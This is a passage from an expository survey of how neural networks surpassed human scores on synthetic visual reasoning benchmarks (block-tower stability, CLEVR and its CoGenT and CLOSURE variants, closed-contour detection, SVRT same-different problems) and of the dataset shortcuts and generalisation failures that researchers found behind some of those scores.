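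When the researchers used stethoscopes only to read the network's activations, local stability became easier to predict through most of the layers, then harder near the end, while global stability kept getting easier. This suggests that the network computes something like local stability on the way to its answer and relies on it less in the final layers.

In the suppression experiment, they again gave the main network global labels for easy towers only, while the stethoscope learned local stability. With a suitably negative λ, accuracy on hard towers rose from 66% to 88% and stayed high on easy towers. When the suppression was too strong, performance on the main task also fell.

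The stethoscope's training data included hard towers with their local-stability labels, so the main network was exposed to images it would not otherwise have seen, and these might have helped it. But when the researchers used the same labels with a positive λ, accuracy on hard towers went down. Extra images alone can't explain that difference, so the experiment is good evidence that reliance on local stability caused many of the errors.

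The main network still contained the information after suppression, but in a form that was harder for both the stethoscope and the network's final layers to use. When Fuchs and colleagues froze the main network after this training and let the stethoscope continue to learn, the stethoscope soon predicted local stability as well as it could from an ordinary network.

They also used a stethoscope to help the network trained only on hard towers. This time the stethoscope predicted the joint at which an unstable tower fails, and a positive λ encouraged the main network to represent that location. Average accuracy over all four types rose from 51% to 90%. The network could therefore learn a much better rule from those images, but training on the labels "stable" and "unstable" alone had not produced one.

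### Could this cue explain the 2016 result?

The local-stability experiments used a different dataset and network from the human comparison by Lerer and colleagues. They show a likely way for a network to score above the human level, but they do not show that PhysNet did so this way. Fuchs and colleagues also tested no human participants, so there is no human accuracy on the hard towers for comparison.

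A network could use the cue to classify every two-block tower correctly, and these made up about a third of the towers in the 2016 dataset by Lerer and colleagues. A two-block tower has only one joint, with a single block above it, so local and global stability are the same.

Zhang and colleagues also report that they drew each block's horizontal position from a normal distribution centred on the block below, with a standard deviation of 0.29 block widths. If the shifts in the two horizontal directions are independent and the blocks are aligned, about half the four-block towers are stable, as the researchers intended. Local and global stability then agree on about 82% of the towers.

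A rule that checked local stability but ignored counterbalancing would therefore score about 82% on such a test, well above the 65.5% that people achieved. LeNet scored 90.1% and the pretrained AlexNet 94.6%, so both networks must have used more than local stability.

Groth and colleagues offer further evidence that networks can learn more than local stability. They trained Inception-v4 on ShapeStacks, a collection of 20,000 simulated stacks that also includes cylinders and spheres. They then froze an unstable structure and used the network's predictions to choose where to put an extra object on top so that the structure would stand. The method usually succeeded, even though centring the object on the one below would not have worked.

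The evidence about which parts of the image the network relies on is weaker. In 79.9% of unstable stacks, the part that most affected the network's prediction lay in the region around the point of failure. But a point chosen at random on the tower would fall inside that region 59.0% of the time.

People may not do well on the hard towers either. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' experiments usually expected precariously balanced towers to fall, and a counterbalanced tower of type C looks precarious. Removing the cue from a benchmark could therefore lower a network's score, but people might still not outscore it.

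### The same pattern in newer models

In *From Diagnosis to Improvement*, Han, Gao and colleagues (2025) later used ShapeStacks to test several *vision language models*, which take images and text as input and answer in words. The best, OpenAI's o3, scored 64.1%, while human experts scored 77.9%. All nine open models whose biases the researchers measured shifted towards answering "unstable" when the blocks were visibly misaligned. People make this mistake too, and the researchers suggest that the models may have learned it from human-made data.

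They then fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on ShapeStacks, which raised its accuracy from 52.2% to 77.1%, almost the experts' score. The fine-tuned model scored 65.8% on two-dimensional towers. It scored 50.9% on scenes where something disturbs a stack, hardly better than before fine-tuning.

The 2016 photographs are still useful for testing whether such training transfers. In *Testing the limits of fine-tuning to improve reasoning in vision language models*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on synthetic towers of two to four blocks. The models scored 68% to 83% on new towers of the same kind, while people averaged 62% to 71%, depending on the height. On the photographs, the larger model did better than chance only for four-block towers.

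In another version of the experiment, the researchers replaced the correct labels with people's answers, which were right only 63.5% of the time. The resulting model was somewhat less accurate on the synthetic towers but transferred better to the photographs. Training on the correct labels may have encouraged the model to use details specific to the synthetic images, which people's answers reflected less closely.

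Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, found an even larger gap with a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B. They trained one copy on correct answers and another by trial and error, with a reward for each correct judgement. The copies scored 96.9% and 94.3% on synthetic towers, but 59% and 60% on 100 of the photographs, both below the human average.

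Their generator displaced only the top block and always used the same camera angle and block size. The researchers note that a small set of pixels along the image's horizontal centre line is therefore enough to determine whether the tower is stable. They could also read the correct answer from the model's internal activity before any fine-tuning. They suspect shortcut learning, but maps of the model's attention were too noisy to show which parts of the image it used.

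## CLEVR: above human accuracy on questions about rendered objects

Researchers identified the local-stability cue in block towers only after networks had outscored people. Johnson, Li and colleagues (2016) tried to remove such cues from the start when they designed *CLEVR*, a benchmark of questions about computer-generated scenes. The name is pronounced "clever", after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to answer questions but was reacting to the questioner's face. Within a year, a network had scored higher than people on the benchmark.

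### How the generator makes scenes and questions

The CLEVR generator places three to ten objects at random. Each is a cube, sphere or cylinder, small or large, rubber or metal, and has one of eight colours, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 × 8 = 96 kinds of object. The objects never intersect, and every one is at least partly visible. The generator records every object's properties and position.

Every question exists both as an English sentence and as a small program. For "How many red things are there?", the program takes all the objects, keeps the red ones and counts them. Longer questions chain more steps, such as finding everything left of a given object. The questions belong to 90 families, each with a program template and about four wordings. To make a question, the generator picks a family, fills in the template's blanks, runs the program on the list of objects and stores the result as the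 answer. Johnson and colleagues produced 100,000 images and almost a million questions.

Filling in the blanks at random would produce many bad questions. "What colour is the cube to the right of the sphere?" has no single answer if several cubes are there, and a model can ignore the sphere if the scene contains only one cube. The generator avoids both kinds of question. It also discards questions until the answers within each family are about equally common, so a model gains little by guessing the most frequent one.

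Johnson and colleagues checked the result with *partial-input baselines*, which are models that lack some of the information the intended rule needs. One baseline, an LSTM (a network that reads text word by word), received the questions but not the images. It did no better than guessing on questions about an object's colour, size, shape or material. But it scored about 60% on yes-or-no questions about whether an object exists, possibly because a longer description, such as "large red cube" instead of "red cube", makes "no" more likely to be correct.

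Some cues in the images also remained. A model can often find "the purple cube in front of the sphere" by looking for a purple cube in the front half of the picture, without using the sphere. When Johnson and colleagues excluded the questions that could be answered this way, their best model did significantly worse on questions about an object's properties.

### The relation network

That model scored 68.5% overall. Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017), in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, reached 95.5% with a *relation network*, which compares every part of an image with every other part. A convolutional network first turns the image into a grid of cells, each described by a list of numbers and its position. An LSTM turns the question into another list, q. The relation network then computes

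answer = f( Σ g(oᵢ, oⱼ, q) ),

where oᵢ and oⱼ are two cells and the sum runs over all pairs. The small network g examines one pair in the light of the question, and a second network, f, turns the total into an answer. A grid of 8 by 8 cells, for instance, has 64 × 64 = 4,096 ordered pairs.

The network receives no information about which cells contain objects, and a cell may cover half a cube or only background. Since the same g processes every pair of cells, the network can learn to recognize "the same size" once instead of separately for each pair of locations in the image.

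The table compares its accuracy, in per cent, with that of people and of the LSTM that saw only the questions.

| Question type | Question only | People | Relation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 41.7 | 86.7 | 90.1 |
| Existence | 61.1 | 96.6 | 97.8 |
| Comparing numbers | 69.8 | 86.5 | 93.6 |
| Asking for a property | 36.8 | 95.0 | 97.9 |
| Comparing properties | 51.8 | 96.0 | 97.1 |
| All | 46.8 | 92.6 | 95.5 |

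Santoro and colleagues called this "super-human performance" and took it as evidence that their network could reason about relations. They found some further support in tests on a simpler set of images they had made. The relation network scored above 94% on questions about relations between objects, while a similar network without the pairwise comparison reached only 63%.

The human accuracy of 92.6% comes from Johnson and colleagues, who gave 5,500 random test questions to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Three workers answered each question and the majority answer counted, so a typical worker may have scored lower. Sampling error is only about 0.7 percentage points either way, too little to explain a lead of 2.9 points. How carefully the workers answered long questions could matter more.

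The network's lead over humans is largest, at 7.1 points, on questions that compare two numbers. These questions have two possible answers, and the question-only LSTM gets 69.8% of them right, its best result relative to guessing. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a group's size may be related to the length of its description, since "red things" will usually outnumber "small red metal things". Part of the lead could therefore come from wording, although we can't tell from these scores whether the relation network used it. The lead is only 1.1 points on questions that compare properties, which Santoro and colleagues considered heavily relational.

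The result soon became a standard example of machine reasoning. Storrs and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience*, list it among the successes of neural networks, but warn that doing well on a task is not strong evidence that a model works the way people do. *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts* (2020) repeats the word "superhuman" and notes that CLEVR has only 96 combinations of object properties. With 70,000 training images, a network sees each combination thousands of times, so the ordinary test contains no unfamiliar objects.

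### CoGenT: swapping the colours

Johnson and colleagues had already built a test with unfamiliar objects, the Compositional Generalization Test (CoGenT). In condition A, cubes are only blue, brown, grey or yellow, and cylinders are only cyan, green, purple or red. Condition B swaps the two sets of colours. Spheres can be any colour in both conditions. Researchers train models on A and test them on both.

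Other models that beat the relation network on CLEVR did much worse on B than on A. The first two columns of figures below give accuracy after training on A alone, and the last two give accuracy after further training on about 30,000 questions from B.

| Model | A | B | A, after training on B | B, after training on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PG+EE | 96.6 | 73.7 | 76.1 | 92.7 |
| FiLM | 98.3 | 75.6 | 80.8 | 96.9 |
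| TbD | 98.8 | 75.4 | 96.9 | 96.3 |
| MAC | 96.9 | 79.5 | 92.1 | 95.6 |

PG+EE translates the question into a program and runs it on a chain of small networks. *FiLM* (2017) uses the question to strengthen or weaken particular image features. TbD, from *Transparency by Design* (2018), also follows a program, but its steps pass along maps showing how much weight the model gives each part of the image. MAC works in steps, each focusing on some words and some parts of the image. The MAC figures are from *On transfer learning using a MAC model variant* (2018), where Marois, Jayram and colleagues warn that the published scores probably come from different test sets, so small differences between models mean little. A model that follows the question's grammatical structure held up somewhat better, falling from 97.35% to 83.50% in *Interpretable Visual Question Answering by Reasoning on Dependency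 Trees* (2018).

Marois and colleagues trained a simplified version of MAC on ordinary CLEVR, where every shape comes in every colour, and it scored 95.5% on A and 95.6% on B, so condition B is not harder in itself. After training on A alone, the same model scored 95.9% on A and 78.7% on B. The combinations of shape and colour missing from A must therefore account for most of the drop.

### CLOSURE: familiar phrases in new questions

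Unlike CoGenT, which changes the images, *CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) changes only the questions. CLEVR questions pick out objects by position ("left of the cube") or by a shared property ("the same size as the cube"). In the original questions, shared-property phrases never appear in certain places, such as after "or". *CLOSURE* puts them there, using only words and constructions that the models already knew. One question asks how many things are cubes or are cylinders of the same size as the red object.

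They wrote seven new types of question and tested models trained on ordinary CLEVR. FiLM had scored 97.0% on CLEVR and MAC 98.5%. NS-VQA, which turns the question into a program and runs it with ordinary code, had scored almost 100%. The last column shows MAC's accuracy after it also trained on 36 examples of each new type, 252 in all.

| New question | FiLM | MAC | NS-VQA | MAC with new examples |
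|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence, "same as" phrase containing a position | 93.4 | 99.0 | 98.3 | 99.0 |
| Existence, position phrase containing "same as" | 62.0 | 76.8 | 97.3 | 95.6 |
| Comparison with one "same as" phrase | 66.2 | 65.3 | 96.1 | 80.7 |
| Comparison with "same as" and a position | 65.8 | 66.2 | 95.4 | 83.3 |
| Counting with "or" and "same as" | 34.4 | 75.2 | 69.5 | 91.3 |
| Counting with "or", "same as" and a position | 35.2 | 70.4 | 50.4 | 88.4 |
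| Property, with "and", "same as" and a position | 41.4 | 63.7 | 33.3 | 93.0 |

The models had no trouble with the first type only. FiLM scored 62% to 66% on the next three types, which is poor because random guessing would get half of the existence and comparison questions right. The answers to the counting questions were 1, 2 and 3 in equal numbers, so FiLM's scores of 34.4% and 35.2% are about what it would get by always giving the same answer. It scored 91% and 75% on the most similar questions of the original kind.

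Across ten training runs, the standard deviation of MAC's accuracy was 0.11 points on CLEVR but 25 points on the "and" questions. This is the kind of underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described.

A few new examples raised accuracy considerably, though MAC stayed well below its usual level on comparisons. NS-VQA reached 100% on every question type when the new examples included the correct programs. When it had to find the programs by trial and error, it reached only 51.2% on the "and" questions.

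### Shortcut or failure to recombine?

The drop on CoGenT has two possible explanations. A model might be using a shortcut, telling cubes from cylinders by colour, which works perfectly in condition A once it has identified the spheres. Or the drop may be a *failure to recombine*, in which a model handles familiar parts correctly but not a new combination of them, and no superficial cue determines its answer. For example, it might recognise cubes and recognise red, but fail the first time it sees a red cube.

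Changing which objects are missing can't fully separate the two, because leaving out a combination of colour and shape always creates a cue. If a training set has no red cubes, for example, "red" reliably means "not a cube" within that set. The model's errors are more informative. If it uses a colour shortcut, it should call a grey cylinder a cube. Colour should also interfere with judgements of shape more than shape interferes with judgements of colour, since in condition A colour decides between cube and cylinder, while shape only narrows the colours down to four.

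TbD's errors match both predictions. It identified shape correctly with a probability of 0.90 on combinations from condition A and 0.22 on those from condition B. For colour, the probabilities were 0.91 and 0.84. When the model looked for cubes, its map skipped a cyan cube and partly highlighted a brown cylinder. Marois and colleagues found a similar case with MAC, which correctly located a grey cylinder but gave its shape as "cube". Merely lacking the combination would not explain why a model so consistently gets the colour right and the shape wrong. *SORNet* (2021) also attributes the gap to spurious links between shape and colour.

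The best model in the original CLEVR study also had a bias in the other direction. Its accuracy on the colour of cubes and cylinders fell from 85% to 51% after the swap, but stayed about the same for spheres. It had apparently learned which colours each shape could have.

FiLM's case is mixed. It learned that cubes are not cyan, which is true of its training images and false in condition B. But it could still use what it knew about cyan and about cubes when the researchers combined the two for it. FiLM turns each question into a list of numbers that control how it processes the image. For "How many cyan cubes are there?", the researchers calculated this list from three other questions:

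cyan cubes = cyan spheres + brown cubes − brown spheres.

With these numbers, the model counted the cyan cubes correctly. The method could be applied to about a third of the questions in condition B, and it raised accuracy on them from 71.5% to 80.7%. So colour had not completely replaced shape inside the network, and at least some of the errors came from failing to combine things that the network could already recognise.

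The CLOSURE results look much more like failures to recombine. The images are of the usual kind, and nobody has identified a simple property of the questions that predicts the wrong answers. For models that use programs, the researchers could also locate much of the problem. One such model, Vector-NMN, scored 32.5% on the "and" questions when it wrote its own programs and 86.3% when given the correct ones. It could carry out most of the new combinations but often failed to translate the questions into correct programs. An older design, Tensor-NMN, scored only 44.8% on the simpler "or" questions even with correct programs, so its parts did not work reliably in a new order.

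The translation step could still involve a shortcut. Position phrases always follow "and" in the original questions, and a model might have learned to expect one there whatever the sentence says. To establish that, researchers would have to check whether the incorrect programs contain a position where the question has "the same size as".

### What remains of the lead over people

The colour shortcut can't explain why networks beat people on CLEVR, because colour doesn't predict shape in the original images. Even in condition A, where the shortcut was available, it barely raised scores, with FiLM scoring 98.3% there and 97.7% on ordinary CLEVR. In Colored MNIST, by contrast, the colour cue raised a network's score well above that of anyone who read the digits correctly. The known cues in CLEVR are wording and position in the image, and a network using wording alone scores only 46.8%.

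In *Measuring CLEVRness*, Mouselinos, Michalewski and Malinowski (2022) tested the relation network, which does not appear in the CoGenT and CLOSURE comparisons above. They trained a second network to move the objects in a scene so that the model under test would change its answer. A program checked that the correct answer stayed the same and that the objects stayed within CLEVR's usual boundaries. The second network learned only from the model's answers, without access to its internal workings.

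The relation network, which scored 93.2% in their version, fell to an average of 80.5% when the second network could specialise in ten questions. In the worst run, it fell from 100% to 47%. With sets of 1,000 questions, it still averaged 90.5%. MDETR, a later model with 99.7% on CLEVR, averaged 93.7% on the small sets and 98.5% on the large ones. So these models handled the changes in most scenes, but a targeted search found arrangements where they failed. A separate object detector still identified the objects correctly after the moves, and a small experiment with people also suggested that the scenes had not become unusually hard. The test doesn't show which rule the models used, so it can't establish that they relied on a shortcut.

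Other errors are hard to reconcile with a general ability to reason. FiLM counted one grey object and two cyan ones, then answered that the numbers were equal. It also did much worse on questions that people had written about CLEVR images, scoring 56.6% before further training and 75.9% after it, but those questions contain new words and ideas, so they test more than recombination. *SpatialSim*, a paper on recognising arrangements of objects, cites work in which relation networks had difficulty learning to judge whether two shapes are the same. The superhuman score holds for CLEVR's templated questions about its 96 kinds of object, but Santoro and colleagues' broader claim about relational reasoning needs more support than this score.

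Newer multimodal models need different tests. They learn from large collections of images and text that probably include plenty of red cubes, so swapping CLEVR's colours would not give them an unfamiliar object. *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025) tested eight of these models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and reported counting failures in compositional tasks, though stronger models have since appeared. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025) note in *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* that benchmarks of CLEVR's generation use fixed, public test sets, while the training data of current models come from across the web and are largely undisclosed. A high CLEVR score from such a model could therefore partly reflect earlier exposure to the benchmark.

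## Closed contours and same-or-different shapes: high scores from local features

A CLEVR question involves language, several objects and often several steps, so it is hard to tell which part of the task a network has solved in an unintended way. Other researchers have used much simpler images, mostly black outlines on a plain background, and asked a single question, either whether a line is closed or whether two shapes are the same. Networks have scored above people on both tasks, and in several cases researchers showed that a network could reach its score without the skill the task was meant to test.

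### Is the outline closed?

In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) generated images, each containing one open or closed main outline made of three to nine straight segments. Their program places corners at random angles and distances around a centre and joins them. To make an open outline, it uses two different distances at one of the angles, which leaves a gap of 20 to 50 pixels. Each image is 256 pixels wide and contains 10 to 25 distractors, which are single lines or pairs of joined lines with segments 32 to 64 pixels long. The researchers generated the images in pairs that differed only in the main outline, so that open and closed images would have similar statistics.

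Psychologists think people do this task by *contour integration*, linking the segments of a line into one shape. This requires information from across the image, because most small pieces of an open outline look just like pieces of a closed one. Convolutional networks seem to rely mainly on local detail, so Funke and colleagues expected the task to be difficult for them.

After fine-tuning on 14,000 images, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet classified new images as open or closed contours with 99.95% accuracy. Nineteen people averaged 88.39% under different conditions. They saw an open and a closed image one after the other and had to pick the closed one, which is easier than judging a single image, but each image appeared for only a tenth of a second. They would probably have done better with more time.

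To see what the network had learned, the researchers tested it on 15 variations without any further training.

| Change to the images | ResNet-50's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No distractors, distractors with one long and one short segment, or more sides on the main outline | high |
| Curved outlines 50 or 100 pixels across | high |
| Curved outlines plus a dashed closed curve, or plus one to four open curves | high |
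| Curved outlines 150 pixels across | moderately lower |
| Lines without the grey pixels that smooth their edges | lower |
| Three changes of line width | near chance |
| White lines, or white lines with black borders | near chance |
| Dashed curved outlines | near chance |

Funke and colleagues chose the best decision threshold for each variation, so a badly placed threshold can't explain the network's failures. They expected people to do well on all 15 variations but tested them on only one, the white lines. People scored 90.52% on the white lines, slightly more than on the black ones, while the network was close to guessing, so the change of colour reversed their ranking.

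It is less clear what the network was doing instead. A network that traced whole outlines but recognised only thin black lines as lines would fail the same tests. Funke and colleagues note that it is hard to prove their network had not learned what "closed" means.

### A network that sees only small patches

They also asked how well a model could do without contour integration. BagNet-33 is a version of ResNet-50 that takes each piece of evidence from a patch of only 33 by 33 pixels. It adds up the evidence from all the patches but never relates the lines in one patch to those in another. It serves as a partial-input baseline, like the CLEVR model that received only the questions, not the images.

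BagNet-33 reached almost 90%, about the same as people. Maps of the evidence from each patch showed that it often recognised an open outline by a loose end on a short segment. The distractors also had loose ends, but their segments were all about as long as a patch is wide, or longer, so a short segment with a loose end could only belong to an open main outline. The generator's rule for the length of distractors, which has nothing to do with closedness, had created this cue. An open outline whose loose ends both lay on long segments would lack the cue, which may be why BagNet-33 did not score higher.

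This cue doesn't work on one of the 15 variations, where the distractors have one long and one short segment. BagNet-33 failed on that variation but ResNet-50 did well, so ResNet-50 can't have depended heavily on the same cue. The small-patch model shows that a human-level score on these images does not require contour integration, but it does not identify the rule behind the 99.95%.

### Same or different?

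The other task comes from the *Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test* (SVRT), which Fleuret and colleagues created in 2011 to compare people with machines. It consists of 23 problems, each with two classes of images that differ by an abstract rule. In problem 1, each image shows two outlines that are either identical or different. In problem 9, each image shows three shapes, and its class depends on whether the largest is between the other two. Human participants are not told the rule. They guess the class of each image, then learn the right answer, and usually work out the rule within 20 examples.

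In *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018) trained nine networks with two to six convolutional layers on every problem. Even the best of the nine did worse on problems about sameness than on problems about position. People learned problem 20, where one shape may be the mirror image of the other, from about six examples, but no network got significantly above chance on it after a million examples.

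The problems also differ in how many shapes they show and how these look, which could have made some of them harder. Ricci and colleagues therefore built a second test that used the same images for both kinds of question. Each image contained small black-and-white checkered squares. They trained one network to tell whether the squares lay side by side or one above the other, and another to tell whether any two were identical. The position question was always easy. On the sameness question, more than half of the training runs never got above chance once the image was wider than 60 pixels, even with 20 million training images.

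The researchers suggest that the networks learn filters that subtract one region of the image from another. If the two regions contain identical squares, the result is zero. But each filter works only for squares in a particular relative position, and a larger image allows many more such positions. This would explain why larger images made learning harder while larger squares did not. Such a network would learn to compare squares in particular layouts rather than learn a general rule for sameness.

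### Scores above people from side effects of the generator

Two years earlier, *25 years of CNNs* (Stabinger, Rodríguez-Sánchez and Piater, 2016) had found the same divide using LeNet and GoogLeNet, except on four problems that seemed to require comparing shapes. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Problem | What separates the classes | People | LeNet | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Whether two pairs of identical shapes are the same distance apart | 70 | 76 | 86 |
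| 8 | Whether a shape contains a smaller copy of itself | 100 | 94 | 91 |
| 16 | Whether shapes on the right are copies or mirror images of those on the left | 78 | 98 | 50 |
| 17 | Whether the distances involving three identical shapes out of four are equal | 78 | 75 | 95 |

The human figures are estimates. Fleuret and colleagues had recorded whether each person worked out the rule, so Stabinger and colleagues counted those who did as 100% accurate and the others as 50%. If 16 of 20 people solved a problem, for example, the group's accuracy would be (16 + 4/2)/20 = 90%.

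By this measure, at least one of the networks beat people on problems 6, 16 and 17. To test whether the networks were comparing shapes, Stabinger and colleagues made new versions of problems 6, 8 and 17 in which all the shapes in an image were identical. Comparing shapes could no longer help, but the results were similar. LeNet scored 75% on problem 6 and 95% on problem 8, almost exactly as before. The networks must have used some other pattern left in the images by the generator. The researchers did not identify it, though the positions of the shapes are an obvious candidate.

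LeNet's high score on Problem 16 had a different explanation. LeNet used images 64 pixels wide, while GoogLeNet used images 224 pixels wide, so the researchers suspected that LeNet's score was a side effect of drawing the shapes so small. When they trained LeNet on images 128 pixels wide, its accuracy dropped from 98% to 50%. This is one of the clearest cases of a model scoring above humans because of an accident in how the images were generated.

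Simple measurements are also enough to score highly on some of these problems. *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts* reports that the best method in the original SVRT study counted the black pixels in many rectangles and measured the distribution of edges and the strength of different wave patterns. It scored 98% on problem 1, the same as people, and 100% on problem 16. The wave patterns matter because two exact copies of a shape leave a regular trace in them. A later method based on these patterns reached 100% on problem 1 with just 20 training images.

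In *Understanding the Computational Demands Underlying Visual Reasoning*, Vaishnav, Cadene and colleagues (2021) suspect another shortcut in problem 15, which shows four shapes that are either all identical or not. Their networks learned it about as easily as problems about position. The networks may have relied on the overall layout, since identical shapes form a neat square and different ones form something more like a trapezoid.

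### Larger networks learn the test

These side effects occurred in only a few problems, and small networks still failed most of the other sameness problems. Funke and colleagues then fine-tuned the pretrained ResNet-50 on 28,000 images per problem, and it scored above 90% on all 23. Its average was about 99%, compared with an estimated 93% for people. The earlier failures were therefore partly due to the networks' small size and their training. Sameness problems still needed more data than the others, and accuracy on them fell faster when Funke and colleagues cut the training set to 1,000 images.

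This network may not have learned to compare shapes properly. The generator draws each outline at random, so two different shapes rarely look alike. *Arguments for the Unsuitability of Convolutional Neural Networks for Non-Local Tasks* (2021) points out that an approximate comparison is therefore enough to tell them apart, and attributes the success on SVRT largely to this flaw. A network could detect a few local features, such as three sharp corners, and answer "same" whenever both shapes seem to have them. *Evaluating the Progress* shows pairs of different shapes that a trained ResNet-50 misclassified on problem 1, and they share such features. A few errors picked out by eye are weak evidence, but if this explanation is right, the network should wrongly answer "same" when two different shapes consist of the same parts.

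### The same question with other shapes

In *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, Puebla and Bowers (2022) trained networks on problem 1 and tested them on the same rule with nine new styles of shape.

They measured performance by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen "same" image a higher score for sameness than a randomly chosen "different" one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On new images in the original style, every network scored above 0.9. The table shows the results for the other styles, including those of the relation network, which had beaten people on CLEVR. The last column gives the relation network's results after training on the original shapes and every new style except the one in that row.

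| Style of shape | ResNet-50, original style only | Relation network, original style only | Relation network, all other styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular polygons | 0.8 or more | 0.8 or more | 0.8 or more |
| Regular polygons | 0.8 or more | 0.8 or more | 0.8 or more |
| Polygons with one side missing | 0.8 or more | 0.8 or more | 0.8 or more |
| Thicker lines | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.8 or more | 0.8 or more |
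| Polygons and scrambled copies | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.8 or more | 0.8 or more |
| Filled polygons | 0.7 or less | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.8 or more |
| Random line colours | 0.7 or less | 0.7 or less | 0.8 or more |
| Arrows | 0.7 or less | 0.7 or less | about 0.7 |
| Bent lines | 0.7 or less | 0.7 or less | 0.7 or less |

The networks did well on shapes that looked like the training images and badly on those that did not. A deeper, 152-layer network showed the same overall pattern. More varied training helped a lot with colours and filled shapes but much less with arrows and bent lines.

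In these two styles, unlike the others, the shapes in a "different" pair have similar parts. Each bent line consists of two open squares joined together, and in a "different" pair the second line is in effect the mirror image of the first. Different arrows have the same parts, with the heads turned the other way. A network that only checks for similar parts would classify these pairs as the same.

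Another experiment helps separate this problem from mere unfamiliarity. Puebla and Bowers again taught sameness only with the original shapes, but they also trained the networks to judge the relative position of the two objects in every style. The networks did this almost perfectly, so they could evidently find the arrows and bent lines. The two ResNets still judged sameness poorly for arrows and bent lines, but no longer for colours or filled shapes. Unfamiliarity probably explains much of the trouble with colours and filled shapes, but it can't easily explain the rest.

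The researchers trained networks on all ten styles and tested them on four more. The networks did acceptably on rectangles but poorly on straight lines, connected squares and connected circles. In those three styles, they tended to call different pairs the same, which is consistent with a rough comparison. The connected squares were the bent lines with a horizontal stroke added, so a small change to a familiar style was enough to cause the failure.

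Puebla and Bowers did not test people on these images, so we don't know how much better than the models people would do. Mirror images can be hard for people too, and human accuracy on problem 16 was about 80%.

A natural remedy is for networks to separate the objects before comparing them. The researchers tried giving a network the two shapes as separate images, but it still did poorly on bent lines and scrambled copies. In *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory*, Puebla and Bowers (2023) then tested five newer designs on 14 sets of images. Some did better than ResNet-50 on the hardest sets, but none did well on every set.

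### Pretraining and the choice of examples

Other networks have transferred much better. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, took a vision transformer pretrained with CLIP on 400 million captioned images. They fine-tuned one version on each of four kinds of object and tested every version on all four. The table gives median accuracy over five runs, in per cent.

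| Fine-tuned on | Outlines | Handwritten characters | Coloured, textured shapes | Photographed objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 96.7 |
| Handwritten characters | 55.3 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 91.2 |
| Coloured, textured shapes | 50.0 | 55.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Photographed objects | 50.0 | 68.0 | 99.8 | 100 |

The network trained on plain outlines transferred to everything else, though one of its five runs did much worse. The network trained on photographs scored perfectly on new photographs but performed at chance on outlines. A researcher who tested only on photographs would have ranked it slightly above the outline-trained network.

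Colour and texture explain part of the difference. In the coloured set, different objects differed in shape, colour and texture, so comparing any one of these was enough to tell them apart. When the researchers trained the same architecture on this set without pretraining, it classified 86% of pairs that shared only their colour as "same", compared with 15% of pairs that shared only their shape. Pretraining weakened this bias, but the pretrained network still classified 89% of pairs with the same colour and texture but different shapes as "same". After fine-tuning on plain grey shapes instead, it did so for only 2%.

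The pretrained transformers also scored 80% to 90% on rendered 3D objects, where rotation and lighting made images of identical objects differ pixel by pixel, so they must have learned something more general than matching pixels. But Tartaglini and colleagues did not test them on the arrows or bent lines.

### Training across many small tasks

In *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025), Gupta, Rane and colleagues changed the training method instead. They used small networks of the kind that had failed in 2018, without pretraining, and images in the original style and the nine from Puebla and Bowers. With ordinary training on all ten styles, average accuracy stayed at about 50%, although a two-layer network learned the scrambled style almost perfectly.

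They then tried *meta-learning*, which trains a network to learn well from a few examples. They divided the images into small tasks called episodes. Each episode uses shapes of a single style and contains four to ten labelled practice images and three test images. A copy of the network takes a small training step on the practice images and then classifies the test images. The method then adjusts the original network's starting weights so that the next copy will make fewer errors on the test images after its training step.

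The difference between the two methods shows in what they minimise. Let Lₜ be the error on task t. Ordinary training looks for one set of weights φ that makes

Σ Lₜ(φ)

as small as possible, where the sum runs over all the tasks. Meta-learning looks for starting weights θ that minimise

Σ Lₜ(θ − α∇Lₜ(θ)),

where α∇Lₜ(θ) is the practice step. The network improves only if what it picks up from some images helps with others. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this favours general features over details such as the angles of particular shapes.

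With this method, a network with six convolutional layers reached almost perfect accuracy on all ten styles. The researchers then left out one style at a time during training and tested the network on it. Accuracy was about 95% or higher for every style except arrows, bent lines and scrambled copies. Even on bent lines, the hardest style, accuracy was consistently above chance.

### Architecture, data or training?

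Before this result, the science magazine Nautilus reported a disagreement about what the failures meant. Puebla thought it "very unlikely" that convolutional networks would solve the problem by themselves. Funke agreed that the tested networks had not learned the general concept but warned against concluding that convolutional networks could never learn it.

The meta-learning result supports Funke's caution. Gupta and colleagues used the same architecture and images for both training methods, so neither the architecture nor the data can explain why one method succeeded and the other stayed near chance. The small networks could represent the relation but did not learn it through ordinary training.

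This comparison is weaker evidence about shortcuts, because the networks with ordinary training had not learned even the familiar styles, whereas the ResNets in the 2022 study had learned them and then failed to transfer. Applying meta-learning to a ResNet would have been a more direct test, but Gupta and colleagues did not do this. Their procedure also includes practice images in every episode. If the network practised on a few labelled images of the left-out style before its test, as this method normally requires, it had help that the ResNets did not get.

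The fine-tuning images also affect transfer. When Tartaglini and colleagues changed only these images, keeping the architecture and pretraining the same, accuracy on outlines ranged from 50.0% to 99.6%. Researchers therefore can't blame a failure to transfer on the architecture until they have also varied the training method and the examples.

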